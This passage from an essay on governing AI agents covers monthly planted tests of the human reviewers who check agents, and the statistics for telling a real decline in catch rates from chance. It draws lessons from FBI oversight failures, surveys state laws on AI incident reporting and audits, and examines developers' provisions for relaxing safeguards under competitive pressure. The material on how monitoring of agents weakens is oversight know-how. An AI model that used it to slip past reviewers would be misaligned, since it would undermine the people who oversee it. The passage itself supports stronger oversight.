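An owner of AI agents who repeats the planted tests every month can see whether the reviewers are getting worse. Suppose they usually catch 90% of the planted cases, or 18 out of 20. If they catch only 12 one month, something has almost certainly changed, because at the old rate they would do that badly only about once in 2,400 tests. A fall to 16 could easily be bad luck, since they would catch 16 or fewer about 13% of the time at the old rate, so smaller declines take several months to confirm.

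The test should run until someone acts on the alarm. If the FBI had planted a suspicious search at Aragoncillo's office in 2004 and timed the response, it might have learned that the security officer would not open the log. Some tests should fall on a holiday or during a launch week, when reviewers are busiest.

Test cases also need updating. Treverton and colleagues found that parts of the FBI's manuals were so out of date that inspectors penalised offices for violations that no longer mattered much and missed more serious ones. Monthly tests can develop the same problem if they keep imitating last year's incidents.

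### Outside audits, the law and the pressure for speed

An outside auditor should choose what to examine, test some controls directly, publish the main findings, and return for a follow-up inspection. The follow-up matters because the FBI agreed to some of the most important changes only when the inspectors returned. An auditor whom the company can replace after a critical report has less influence than an inspector general, so a long fixed contract or an appointment by someone outside the company would help.

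State laws now require parts of this from the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must cover risks from models they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. These laws cover the companies that develop the models, so a business that only runs agents built on them has to set up its own checks. California's law also lets each developer decide whom its security staff report to.

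The developers' policies show that they expect pressure to relax their controls. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 had a similar provision. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to remain more protective than the competitor. This is much better than the FBI's two messages of October 2001, because OpenAI set the conditions before any emergency. But OpenAI's provision did not set a date for restoring the original safeguards, and OpenAI would judge whether its own conditions had been met while under pressure to keep up with a competitor.
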